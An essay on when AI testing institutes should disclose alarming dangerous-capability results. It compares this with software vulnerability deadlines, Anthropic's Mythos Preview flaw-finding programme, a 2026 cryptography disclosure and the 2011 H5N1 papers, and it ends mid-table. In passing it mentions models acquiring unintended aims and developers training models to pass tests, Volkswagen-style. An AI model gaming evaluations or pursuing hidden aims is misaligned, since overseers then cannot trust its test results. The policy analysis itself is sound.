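# When government institutes should publish alarming AI test results

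## Full, staged and private publication of AI test results

Governments and independent groups test advanced AI models for abilities that could cause serious harm, often before developers release them. When a test finds something alarming, the testers must decide whom to tell. Suppose a government institute learns, two weeks before a planned release, that a model can break into a company's computer network and take it over without human help. The developer could delay the release or strengthen the model's safeguards, firms with similar networks could prepare, and lawmakers might want to act. But the finding would also interest criminals. The institute can publish everything at once, release the finding in steps, or tell only the developer and a few officials.

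### What the tests measure and who runs them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguished this from a model's propensity to do harm, which it proposed measuring with separate "alignment evaluations". A model may never use a dangerous ability unprompted, but the ability still matters because a person could misuse the model, or training may have given it aims nobody intended. The paper therefore suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm were it misused or to have such aims.

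Evaluators can't safely test for mass harm by causing it, so they use proxy tests. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes those used by the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body. In some, the model answers questions and a second AI model grades the answers against experts' marking schemes. In others, the model gets software tools and must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Specialists also try to get harmful help out of the model, and human uplift studies compare how people do at a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search. The automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including the write-up. A worrying score triggers slower work by human experts, which can take several more weeks.

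An alarming finding may well arrive in pieces, and its meaning is seldom obvious. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was then called, reported that the accuracy of large language models on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Nobody can tell from a score on a question set whether a beginner could make anything dangerous, and UK AISI itself warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone. Tests can also understate what a model can do, because testers may fail to draw out all its abilities. UK AISI concedes that it has a long way to go before it can claim to have found what a determined attacker could get.

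The evaluators outside the companies include two government bodies and a nonprofit. The British government founded one of these government bodies, UK AISI, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It began in the science department and is now part of the Cabinet Office. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says its mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The paper also says that the institute is not a regulator, does not declare any system safe, and is not responsible for release decisions.

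The American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISSI in autumn 2026, when "Super Intelligence" replaced "AI" in its name. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists six tasks, including testing for cyber, biological and chemical-weapon risks, assessing foreign models, and guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Informing the public is not among the six, and in 2026 an order halted the centre's published evaluations of models.

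METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies how far AI systems can work on their own, including at AI research. It takes no payment for evaluating companies' models, though Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and computing credits for its research. None of the three bodies has a remit to stop a release, so they can mostly respond to a dangerous model only by telling people about it.

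### Audience, detail and timing

An institute with an alarming finding must decide who to tell, how much to tell them, and when. Full disclosure means publishing the finding with its method, numbers and model name as soon as the institute has checked it. Staged disclosure means releasing it in planned steps, to wider audiences or in more detail over time. Private disclosure means telling only the developer, officials or selected defenders, with no plan to publish.

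An institute can combine these choices. It might give the developer and a few power companies the whole finding, including the attack steps, but tell the public nothing until after the model's release. Or it might tell everyone on the same day that the model has the capability, but never publish the method. On the first day, outsiders cannot distinguish a staged disclosure from a private one, because the difference is whether the institute plans to publish later. That plan gives little assurance unless something makes the institute keep to it, which is why researchers who report software flaws often set a publication deadline.

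The time between private and public disclosure can be very short. UK AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute judged that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. But this judgement is about methods in general, which is probably easier to publish than a finding about one company's unreleased product.

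Much of the argument about gradual publication depends on whether the institute stages the details or the conclusion. Staging the details means stating the true conclusion at once while withholding methods or specifics that someone could misuse. Staging the conclusion means stating a milder conclusion than the evidence supports and strengthening it later. In the network example, the institute would stage the details by announcing that the model can take over a company network unaided while keeping the prompts and tools to itself. It would stage the conclusion by announcing "some improvement in cyber skills" and leaving the rest until people had got used to the idea. The first announcement leaves out details but gives readers a true belief, while the second leads them to believe something the institute knows is wrong, so they may put off urgent repairs.

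Outsiders will often struggle to tell which of these an institute has done, because early statements can be mild for good reasons. If the automated tests have produced a worrying score and the expert work has not begun, "possible increase in risk, testing continues" is the honest conclusion, and a stronger statement six weeks later reflects the new evidence. The answer depends on what the institute had good reason to believe on the day it published.

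An institute can also create a false belief without writing a false sentence, by publishing several true, unremarkable results and leaving out the alarming one. Silence can have the same effect when people have come to expect a warning. A publisher who chooses a finding's timing or wording to keep people calm (reassurance-driven disclosure) may stage the conclusion without meaning to.

### How a true result can do harm

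The case for withholding anything rests largely on the idea of an information hazard. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined this as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His survey leaves out the harms of false information, so the damage from a misleadingly mild report must be assessed separately. It also does not weigh the hazards against the benefits of openness. Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response is to proceed as though the hazard did not exist.

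Readers of an AI test result might learn a method they could use to cause harm. Bostrom calls this a data hazard, and his examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. In AI testing, evaluators use prompts and extra training to bring out a model's latent abilities, and Shevlane and colleagues warned that an attacker could try the same techniques on similar models. They also worried that someone could use the test questions as training material. An institute can usually leave all of this out without ordinary readers losing much.

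The fact that something is possible is much harder to keep secret. Once people know that a bomb can work, some will try to build one, and they can figure out the details for themselves. Bostrom called this kind of risk an idea hazard. Shevlane and colleagues used the same nuclear comparison in 2023 to warn that public evaluation results could spur investment in weapons programmes or offensive cyber work. This was an early statement that the results themselves, not only the techniques behind them, could be hazardous.

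Holding back the details does not help when the conclusion itself is dangerous, so an institute can then only delay publication or disclose the result privately. It is unclear how often AI testers are in that position. Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can try it, and secrecy loses most of its value. The risk looks most serious when the developer keeps the model in-house, where the main concern is that states and rival laboratories would learn that the ability is within reach.

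Results published before a model's release may also let rivals guess roughly how good the model is, because dangerous abilities tend to rise with general ability. Shevlane and colleagues feared that a rival would then rush its own release or cut safety work to catch up. They sketched a policy under which developers would promptly tell each other about alignment failures, report a dangerous ability only when it passed a high threshold, and withhold further detail until deployment. Much of this risk disappears once the model is released, so it can justify a short delay but hardly permanent silence.

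Evaluators also have reason to keep tests secret because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass them. Shevlane and colleagues compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal and recommended keeping some tests private. UK AISI gave the risk of manipulation as its reason for keeping its methodology confidential.

### Who gains from knowing

Lawmakers and the public mostly need the conclusion. A legislator deciding whether to require testing needs to know which abilities AI models have, how sure the testers are and how fast those abilities are changing, but doesn't need the attack prompts. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to give these audiences engaging demonstrations, such as videos, backed by the scores.

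To defend a network, its manager has to know which weaknesses the model exploited, which is very close to what an attacker would like to know. Telling defenders first makes most sense in such a case, provided the institute can identify them and the news does not leak.

A warning about a training method may save rival developers from repeating a mistake, but a high score may make them hurry. Attackers learn the method behind a result if the institute publishes it, and otherwise still get a hint about where to look. Bostrom called the risk from such hints an attention hazard. He noted that the better defenders focus their discussions on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary.

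Keeping quiet is not reliably safer. An adversary who notices concealment may infer that the secret is valuable. Bans can also backfire, as Bostrom illustrated with *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to suppress it. He also quoted Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders whose power comes chiefly from their access to classified information, and observed that restrictions on information have often served special interests. An institute that decides whether its own findings are too dangerous to publish is this kind of insider. Bostrom concluded that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders ask for secrecy, though he did not conclude that secrecy is always wrong.

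### Voluntary access and the promises of 2023

UK AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. According to its founding paper, the institute's work would "depend on access to frontier AI systems". Leading companies had pledged priority access to its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the government said it would seek the same for the institute. CAISI works through voluntary agreements. METR wrote on its website that it did not yet have formal access commitments. For the pilot exercise in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to take part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR first prepared private reports.

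An evaluator that relies on a developer's cooperation has a reason to publish less. An alarming report can bring the developer delays, worried customers and attention from regulators, and the developer also controls the conditions of the next test. UK AISI's list of what it needs for a good evaluation includes a version of the model without the usual refusals, the ability to switch safeguards off, access for further training, technical discussions with the company's staff, enough time before release, and guarantees that the company will not log the tests. A company that felt badly treated could cut back on any of these without making threats or refusing outright, and still say that it cooperates.

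Evaluators also have an incentive to report bad news. A developer gets little credit from an outside test if nobody believes the tester would have reported a bad result, so an evaluator that is too accommodating loses much of its value even to the company. METR refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure, but it still depends on developers for access. It is difficult to judge how strongly these pressures affect reporting in practice, because the argument is about incentives and outsiders can't examine a finding that an institute quietly drops.

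The British government's early statements gave grounds for both publishing results and withholding them. In the institute's founding paper, the government said that governments have a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations", and that the institute would make its work available to the world. It complained that outsiders could not verify the tests companies ran on their own models. But it also said the institute would share results "as appropriate", and argued that only governments could run national-security evaluations because these require very sensitive knowledge. That sensitivity is also a reason to keep some of the institute's results secret.

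By February 2024 the institute was more specific about what it would keep confidential. It said that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information, and that it would not disclose the details of its methodology. It did not say there how it would choose which results to publish. Each restriction has a sensible purpose, but together they leave outside readers about as unable to check the institute's tests as the government had been to check the companies' tests.

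The AI Security Institute's staff worked in need-to-know groups and used code names for the main AI companies and for each pre-deployment test. In its account of its early lessons, the institute said it was still working out how to tell a model's developer about findings that might bear on national security.

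## Software vulnerabilities: private notice with a publication deadline

People who find flaws in software have faced a version of the AI tester's problem for decades. Suppose a researcher discovers a vulnerability, a flaw that lets strangers take over a computer. Attackers can use it before anyone has a repair if she publishes at once, but if she keeps it secret, the software's maker may leave it unfixed for years while attackers find it too. The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes after a fix is released or a deadline passes.

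### From private report to publication

The finder first sends the maker a description of the flaw, usually with steps to reproduce it. The maker checks the report, writes a fix (a patch) and releases it to users. Then the maker, the finder or both publish an advisory, and the flaw gets a number in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

If the maker doesn't answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a long-established American internet security body with government funding. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how its staff check the report, decide whether to take it on and try to reach the maker. They plan to publish 45 days after their first attempt at contact, so the maker can't delay publication by not replying.

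CERT/CC announced the 45-day deadline in October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000), and it still applies. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes flaws "regardless of the existence or availability of patches". It may move the date if attackers are already using the flaw, the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or the repair requires changing an established standard. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC said it would continue to withhold exploits (working examples of an attack).

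Vendors needed a deadline because they pay for the repair while their customers suffer most of the harm from delays. Customers who have never heard of a flaw can't complain about it or switch to another product. The threat of publication gives vendors a reason to hurry that private notice alone does not.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors a longer deadline of 90 days (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the vendor releases a fix within that time, Project Zero publishes its report 30 days after the fix, which gives users time to install it. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline. According to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, Google kept to this policy in 2015 even though the disclosure it required led to a quarrel with Microsoft.

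In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it tells the public about a flaw within a week of reporting it to the vendor. It names the vendor and the product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline, but leaves out the technical details. Willis (2025), who leads the team, explained that fixes are often delayed before they reach users. A chip company may have a patch ready, but phone makers who use the chip must build the patch into their own updates before it protects anyone. Willis called this delay the "upstream patch gap". The list in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* was still growing in November 2026. One entry records only that the team reported a flaw in Apple's "macOS Frameworks" on 30 October and that the 90 days end on 28 January 2027.

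Attackers learn a little from such an entry about where to look, but Apple's frameworks are very large, and anyone who builds on them now knows to expect a patch. The early notice also makes it awkward for Project Zero to drop the matter quietly, because outsiders can see the promised publication date.

### How long the deadline should be

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, models the choice of deadline as an economic problem. A planner acting for the public sets a "protected period" during which the flaw stays secret, and the vendor then decides how fast to work on a patch. The planner can't write the patch and can influence the vendor only through the length of the period.

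An invented example shows the trade-off. A coordinator must set one deadline for all flaws. The shortest time in which a vendor can fix a flaw is 30 days for half of them, 60 days for 40% and 120 days for the other 10%. Because quick work is expensive, a vendor that can meet the deadline uses all the time available, and with no deadline it takes 180 days. A vendor that can't meet the deadline works as fast as possible. While a flaw is secret, the few attackers who have found it on their own do one unit of damage a day. Once it is public, attackers do five units a day. The damage stops when the flaw is fixed.

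| Deadline | Average damage per flaw |
|---|---|
| Publish at once | 255 |
| 30 days | 135 |
| 60 days | 90 |
| 120 days | 120 |
| No deadline | 180 |

With a 60-day deadline, nine flaws in ten cause 60 units of damage each. The hardest tenth each cause 60 units before publication and another 300 in the 60 days between publication and the fix. The average damage per flaw is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 360 = 90 units.

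One more day of secrecy adds one unit of damage for every flaw the vendor could already have fixed, but prevents four for every flaw it still can't fix, because a day of secret exposure replaces a day of public exposure. So the coordinator should lengthen the deadline as long as more than a fifth of the flaws still can't be fixed. In general, if publication multiplies the daily damage by *k*, the threshold is 1/*k*. If publication made attacks twenty times as damaging, the hardest tenth of flaws would determine the best deadline, which would be 120 days. If attackers were already using the flaw widely, *k* would be close to one and there would be little reason to wait, which is why CERT/CC makes an exception for active attacks.

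The example assumes that vendors respond to publicity. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the host of a well-known mailing list about software flaws. They found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors fixed severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source projects were faster than closed-source vendors. Vendors also responded more slowly when CERT/CC had not handled the flaw. The researchers thought this might reflect CERT/CC's better communication with vendors and the value of its analysis, so some of the benefit of coordination may come from having a competent go-between.

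Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering, replotted the same data as a survival curve, which shows the share of flaws still unpatched as time passes, and used it to question the common belief that publicity speeds up repairs. A raw curve can mislead, though. If finders tend to go public when a vendor is slow, the public flaws will include many with slow vendors, and publicity will look useless even where it helped. The 29-day figure comes from flaws dating from 2001 to 2003, and it measures the effect of instant publication, while a deadline works through the threat of later publication. The figure is decent evidence that vendors respond to publicity, but it doesn't show whether a deadline should be 45 or 90 days.

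### Mythos Preview and the flood of reports

In 2026 Anthropic used this system at a scale it was not designed for. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities, and Anthropic gave selected organisations access to it for defensive work under Project Glasswing. The partners had at first asked for confidentiality agreements. Anthropic later loosened these and, according to Tech Brew, told reporters that it wanted key information to spread widely enough to help defenders. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that financial regulators had privately pressed for this because most of them were outside the programme and could not see its findings.

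Anthropic also used Mythos Preview and its other models to search for flaws in open-source software, the freely shared code on which most commercial products depend. Volunteers maintain much of this code. By 2 November 2026 the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, according to Anthropic's public dashboard. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and the maintainers had patched 629, or about one in eight.

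The share of patches is low partly because many of the reports are recent. Some reports may also be false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without an outside check. But people are clearly the bottleneck. Anthropic says human review limits the whole process, and it has confirmed more flaws than it has the capacity to report. It had the same problem with the Firefox browser. Anthropic recalled that while its researchers checked and filed one bug, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the program, and that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, asked for all of them without individual checks.

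Anthropic set a 90-day deadline for flaws it reported in 2026. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens this for reports from 1 January 2027. The company will then aim to share details of critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and of other flaws after 45, or when a patch appears, if that is sooner. It gives maintainers who are making progress 14 more days, and aims for seven days when attackers are already using a flaw. It generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, and it promises to pace its reports to what maintainers can handle.

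The worked example suggests why the right length for the deadline is hard to judge. If one company's model can find a flaw, other models probably will soon, so each day of secrecy becomes more dangerous and the deadline should be shorter. But a maintainer with a hundred reports in the queue needs more time for each, which favors a longer deadline. Anthropic has shortened the deadline and tried to manage the queue by pacing its reports. However, the clock doesn't start until Anthropic sends a report, so a flaw still waiting to be reported has no deadline.

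### Commit now, reveal later

Anthropic publishes a ledger with a "commitment" for each finding it has reported or plans to report, which partly addresses the worry that an organisation holding secret findings could quietly drop the awkward ones. The commitment is a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document with a standard formula (here SHA-3-512). Anyone with the document can quickly compute the same string, but nobody can work backwards from the string to the document, or feasibly write a different document that gives the same string.

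According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company writes up each finding in a fixed format, with the project, the location of the flaw, its severity and the steps to reproduce it. At first it publishes only a hash of that document and a date in a ledger. After reporting the flaw to the maintainer, it adds the status and the severity ratings. When the disclosure window closes, it names the project and releases the original document. Anyone can then hash the document and compare the result with the old ledger entry to check that Anthropic didn't rewrite the finding. By November the ledger had 7,349 entries.

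A matching hash shows that the document existed when the hash appeared, but it doesn't prove the date printed beside it. Anthropic takes that date from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider who wants proof of timing needs a copy of the ledger saved when the hash appeared. The ledger also can't show whether Anthropic entered everything it found. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, the public sees only a struck-through hash and a date, and never learns what the finding was.

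Still, the ledger's dated entries let critics check whether Anthropic meets its deadlines, which outsiders could not do otherwise. About three weeks after the launch, the security company VulnCheck noticed that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without Anthropic revealing them, and that another 168 would reach it within 30 days. It also noted that the disclosure policy seemed to contradict itself. In November, Anthropic publicly lowered three of its totals, including the number of reported flaws, after finding that many reports duplicated one another.

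### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Cryptography keeps bank transfers, messages and passwords secret with mathematical problems too hard for an attacker to solve. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and at OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of that mathematics. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the private talks had been going on since the summer. The companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power.

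The public learned of this on 2 December, when the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which the agency called the combination of these discoveries with quantum computing a "significant threat". The NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that rest on different mathematics. Neither the agency nor the companies published the attacks. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that he had been in a briefing and told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common older methods.

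This mostly meant releasing the details in stages, which suited the case unusually well. A network manager doesn't need to understand the attack to replace RSA, because the replacement already exists and is the same whatever the weakness turns out to be. Google and Mozilla acted on the warning by bringing their own moves forward, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report. It also described a steep fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography.

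It was harder to tell how urgent the problem was. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that officials also said on the day of the notice that there was no immediate threat, and British officials said the same. The problem can still be urgent, because adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A weakness that nobody can exploit today therefore endangers a secret that has to last ten years. Someone who heard only "no immediate threat" could easily miss this. An estimate of the computing power an attack would need might have helped people decide how quickly to move, but attackers could also have used it to decide whether to try.

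The months of silence before December are harder to defend. By 28 November there were already rumours that AI companies were withholding dangerous results. In *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, the mathematical consultant John D. Cook (2026) gave a reason to suspect that they were not. His view was reasonable given what he could see, but it was wrong. Anthropic had also been publishing other cryptographic work. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. On 30 November, Anthropic published further results on the lattice problems behind much post-quantum cryptography. A reader who assumed these publications covered everything Anthropic knew would have been too optimistic.

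Anthropic and OpenAI, meanwhile, could plan ahead. They now intend to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Other organisations have the same work to do but started later. Part of the delay probably went into useful preparation, since the NSA released specific guidelines with its warning. But no deadline required anyone to disclose, and VandeHei reports that the NSA went public sooner than even the companies had expected. The companies also said they would not publish "exact discovery timelines", so outsiders can't check how long the secret lasted. A dated hash would have let them check this without revealing the attack.

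The NSA also reportedly asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI-powered cryptography research, and two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three had done so. VandeHei was less sure that all of them had complied. Reuters also reported that the agency is considering security clearances for people who do sensitive work of this kind, limits on what commercial users can do, and seeing any significant finding first. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking.

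The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepted caution in publishing discoveries but objected to slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomed closer coordination with security agencies and called responsible disclosure essential where defenders need time to assess a discovery and respond. People trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a handful of companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a financial interest in the field, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

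The best reason for a pause is to prevent theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and a pause leaves no new results to steal. But one of Reuters' sources said the pause had lost Anthropic nearly two months of work, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the time in which American researchers could expect to find a weakness first. Goldwasser's position therefore looks stronger, provided the companies can keep their results safe. They say they have restricted access and tightened security, but outsiders can't easily verify this.

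The proposed first look raises another problem, because a coordinator should not benefit from the flaw. CERT/CC gains nothing from leaving software broken. The NSA breaks other people's codes as well as protecting American systems, so it could have a reason to keep a weakness secret other than giving defenders time. A fixed publication date would limit that temptation, but Reuters' account of the proposals doesn't mention one.

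### Where the comparison with AI capabilities breaks down

Cryptography was an awkward fit even in the old system. CERT/CC's policy has always allowed a different timetable when a fix requires changing a standard, because no single vendor can then issue a patch. In the December case the weakness had no owner, but a replacement was already available. A dangerous ability in an AI model is even less like an ordinary software flaw.

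Suppose an institute finds that a model can take over company networks unaided, as in the previous section's example. Private notice gives the developer time to respond, but the developer controls only its own model. If rivals are about 90 days behind, a Project Zero deadline would expire about when a rival's model could do the same, perhaps with weaker safeguards. The developer's fix therefore doesn't end the danger the way a software patch does, and an institute that waited for a complete fix might never publish.

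Far too many organisations must also protect themselves for an institute to brief them all in private. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than a hundred other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Hospitals and water treatment plants were among those at risk. An institute can call a few cloud companies and large banks, which can protect many of their customers. But there are too many hospitals to call, and a hospital that hasn't heard of the danger won't start preparing. Each extra week of private notice therefore helps the organisations that were briefed but leaves all the others a week less to prepare.

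In software, a deadline mainly serves to hurry the vendor, and Arora and colleagues' evidence concerns vendors. With a model's ability, there may be no vendor who could fully fix the problem by working faster. A deadline could still stop the institute, or the developer it depends on for access, from putting off publication indefinitely. CERT/CC publishes with or without a patch, which shows that a deadline can work without a fix. But there is no equivalent of the 29-day estimate for how much faster hospitals prepare after a public warning about AI, so the length of the deadline would be largely guesswork.

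Software flaws are also much easier to check than AI test results. A maintainer who doubts a report can follow the steps in it and watch the program crash, and the outside firms confirmed thousands of Claude's findings this way. Someone who doubts an institute's finding about an unreleased model can't repeat the test unless the developer gives them access.

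## Dangerous biology: the bird flu papers of 2011 and the protein-design gap of 2025

Biologists have also had to decide how much to publish about dangers that no vendor could simply patch. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to omit the methods from studies of bird flu, but abandoned the idea three months later. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers described a gap in the safety checks on DNA orders, and left the most sensitive material with a nonprofit that vets everyone who asks for it. Both groups tried to publish the conclusions and restrict access to the details. The board failed largely because it had nobody to keep the details and pass them to the right people.

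### A flu that spread between ferrets

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. They had probably caught it through direct contact with birds, and it did not spread from person to person. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes the fear among scientists and health officials that a mutation would allow it to do so.

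In 2011 two laboratories with US government funding altered the bird flu virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier, who led the laboratory at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, sent his paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the one at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, sent his to *Nature*.

Fouchier had already told a flu conference in Malta about his result that September. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the experiment "stupid", the result "very bad news" and the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". So it was already public that a laboratory could make such a virus before anyone discussed what to withhold.

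US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. The board advises the government on legitimate research that someone could misuse, and it had no legal power to block or change a paper. In December it unanimously recommended that the journals publish neither paper in full. It judged that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains. It worried most that someone could use the methods to build a virus and start a pandemic deadlier than the 1918 Spanish flu. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the request to the journals unprecedented.

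The board did want people to know the conclusion. Until then, scientists had been unsure whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) describes the board's aim as warning people that it could, while withholding details that someone could misuse. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* says authorised researchers would still get everything.

It is hard to say how much protection the cuts would have given. The board itself noted that both teams had used well-known techniques, so a good laboratory that knew the result was possible might have worked out the rest. Less skilled people would have found it much harder, and even a good laboratory would have lost some months.

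### The board changes its mind

The plan needed a system for deciding who had a legitimate need for the methods, checking those people, sending them the material and stopping them from passing it on. Many of the people with the best claim to the methods worked in countries where the virus was common in birds. No such system existed, and setting one up raised legal questions that the board could not settle.

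In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. After a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. A few days later the US government asked the board to look at revised versions of the papers.

The board met in private on 29 and 30 March, questioned both authors and received a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. It added that Fouchier's paper should leave out anything that would help someone build a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals.

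The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm soon, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus with both of those properties. New evidence about how H5N1 was changing in the wild had also persuaded them that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance and help officials choose vaccine strains. They also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding health information and would share less of their own.

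The six dissenters thought the altered viruses in Fouchier's paper spread through the air and looked as dangerous as the original strain, so the paper would directly help someone who wanted to misuse it. They also doubted the benefits. The virus might evolve along another path in nature, and the published mutations could then distract the people watching for new strains. They said existing surveillance could not detect a fast-moving flu until it had already spread.

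Part of the disagreement was about facts that had been described differently in the autumn. CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reports Fouchier's explanation that the revised paper made clear the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets. Someone who had heard only his remarks the previous September would have been unlikely to guess this. His early description was more alarming than his evidence. This is the reverse of staging the conclusion, but it also left people with a false belief.

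Ken Berns, a member of the board, gave a blunter account of the reversal in *One Study, Two Paths*. "The truth is that they found out they couldn't make redaction work," he said, because there was no good international way to get the details to those who needed them and no agency would take on the job. Both explanations may be true, but Berns's gives little reason to think publication was safe. With no agency to control access, the board could only give the methods to everyone or to nobody, and withholding them would have shut out flu researchers too.

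The US health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year. Both the majority and the dissenters had agreed that the government urgently needed a secure way to share sensitive results with selected people.

### Deciding before the experiment

The government mostly responded by trying to identify such research earlier. Under a policy of 29 March 2012, federal funding agencies had to look closely at work with any of 15 dangerous pathogens or toxins if they could expect it to have one of seven effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. They could require changes to the work or refuse to fund it. Epstein points out that the policy would have covered both H5N1 projects.

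In 2013 the health department added stricter conditions for funding experiments that might make H5N1 spread through the air among mammals. One condition was that the researchers expected to share their results widely, so the department would in effect decide on publication before funding the work. The White House relaxed this in 2017 guidance, asking only that researchers communicate results "responsibly", because sharing them widely might sometimes help someone misuse them.

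The health department reviewed only four proposals in the seven years after it adopted its 2017 framework. Yet in a survey Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Either many of these professionals misunderstood the definition or the reviewers are missing many projects. The rules, including a 2024 revision, also cover only government-funded work.

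An AI testing institute can't avoid its problem in the same way, because it runs the test to find out whether a model has the dangerous ability. But it knows beforehand that the answer may be yes. The board complained that it's bad to start thinking about secrecy only when a manuscript is finished, and the same is true of a test report.

### The gap in DNA screening

A scientist who has designed a protein usually orders the DNA that codes for it from a synthesis company. The company checks the customer, and its software compares the order with sequences known to be dangerous. AI design tools can weaken the software check by generating proteins that might act like a known toxin but whose sequences differ too much from it to be flagged.

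Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann came across the gap in 2023 while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used a computer to generate thousands of altered versions of one well-known toxin. When two synthesis companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, tested them, nearly all passed. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) recounts that a National Security Council official came to the workshop with the paper in his hand and told the researchers they probably did not want to distribute it.

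They borrowed their next steps from software security and even called the gap a "zero day", the term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. The number of people who knew about the gap then grew slowly.

| Date | Who learned of the gap |
|---|---|
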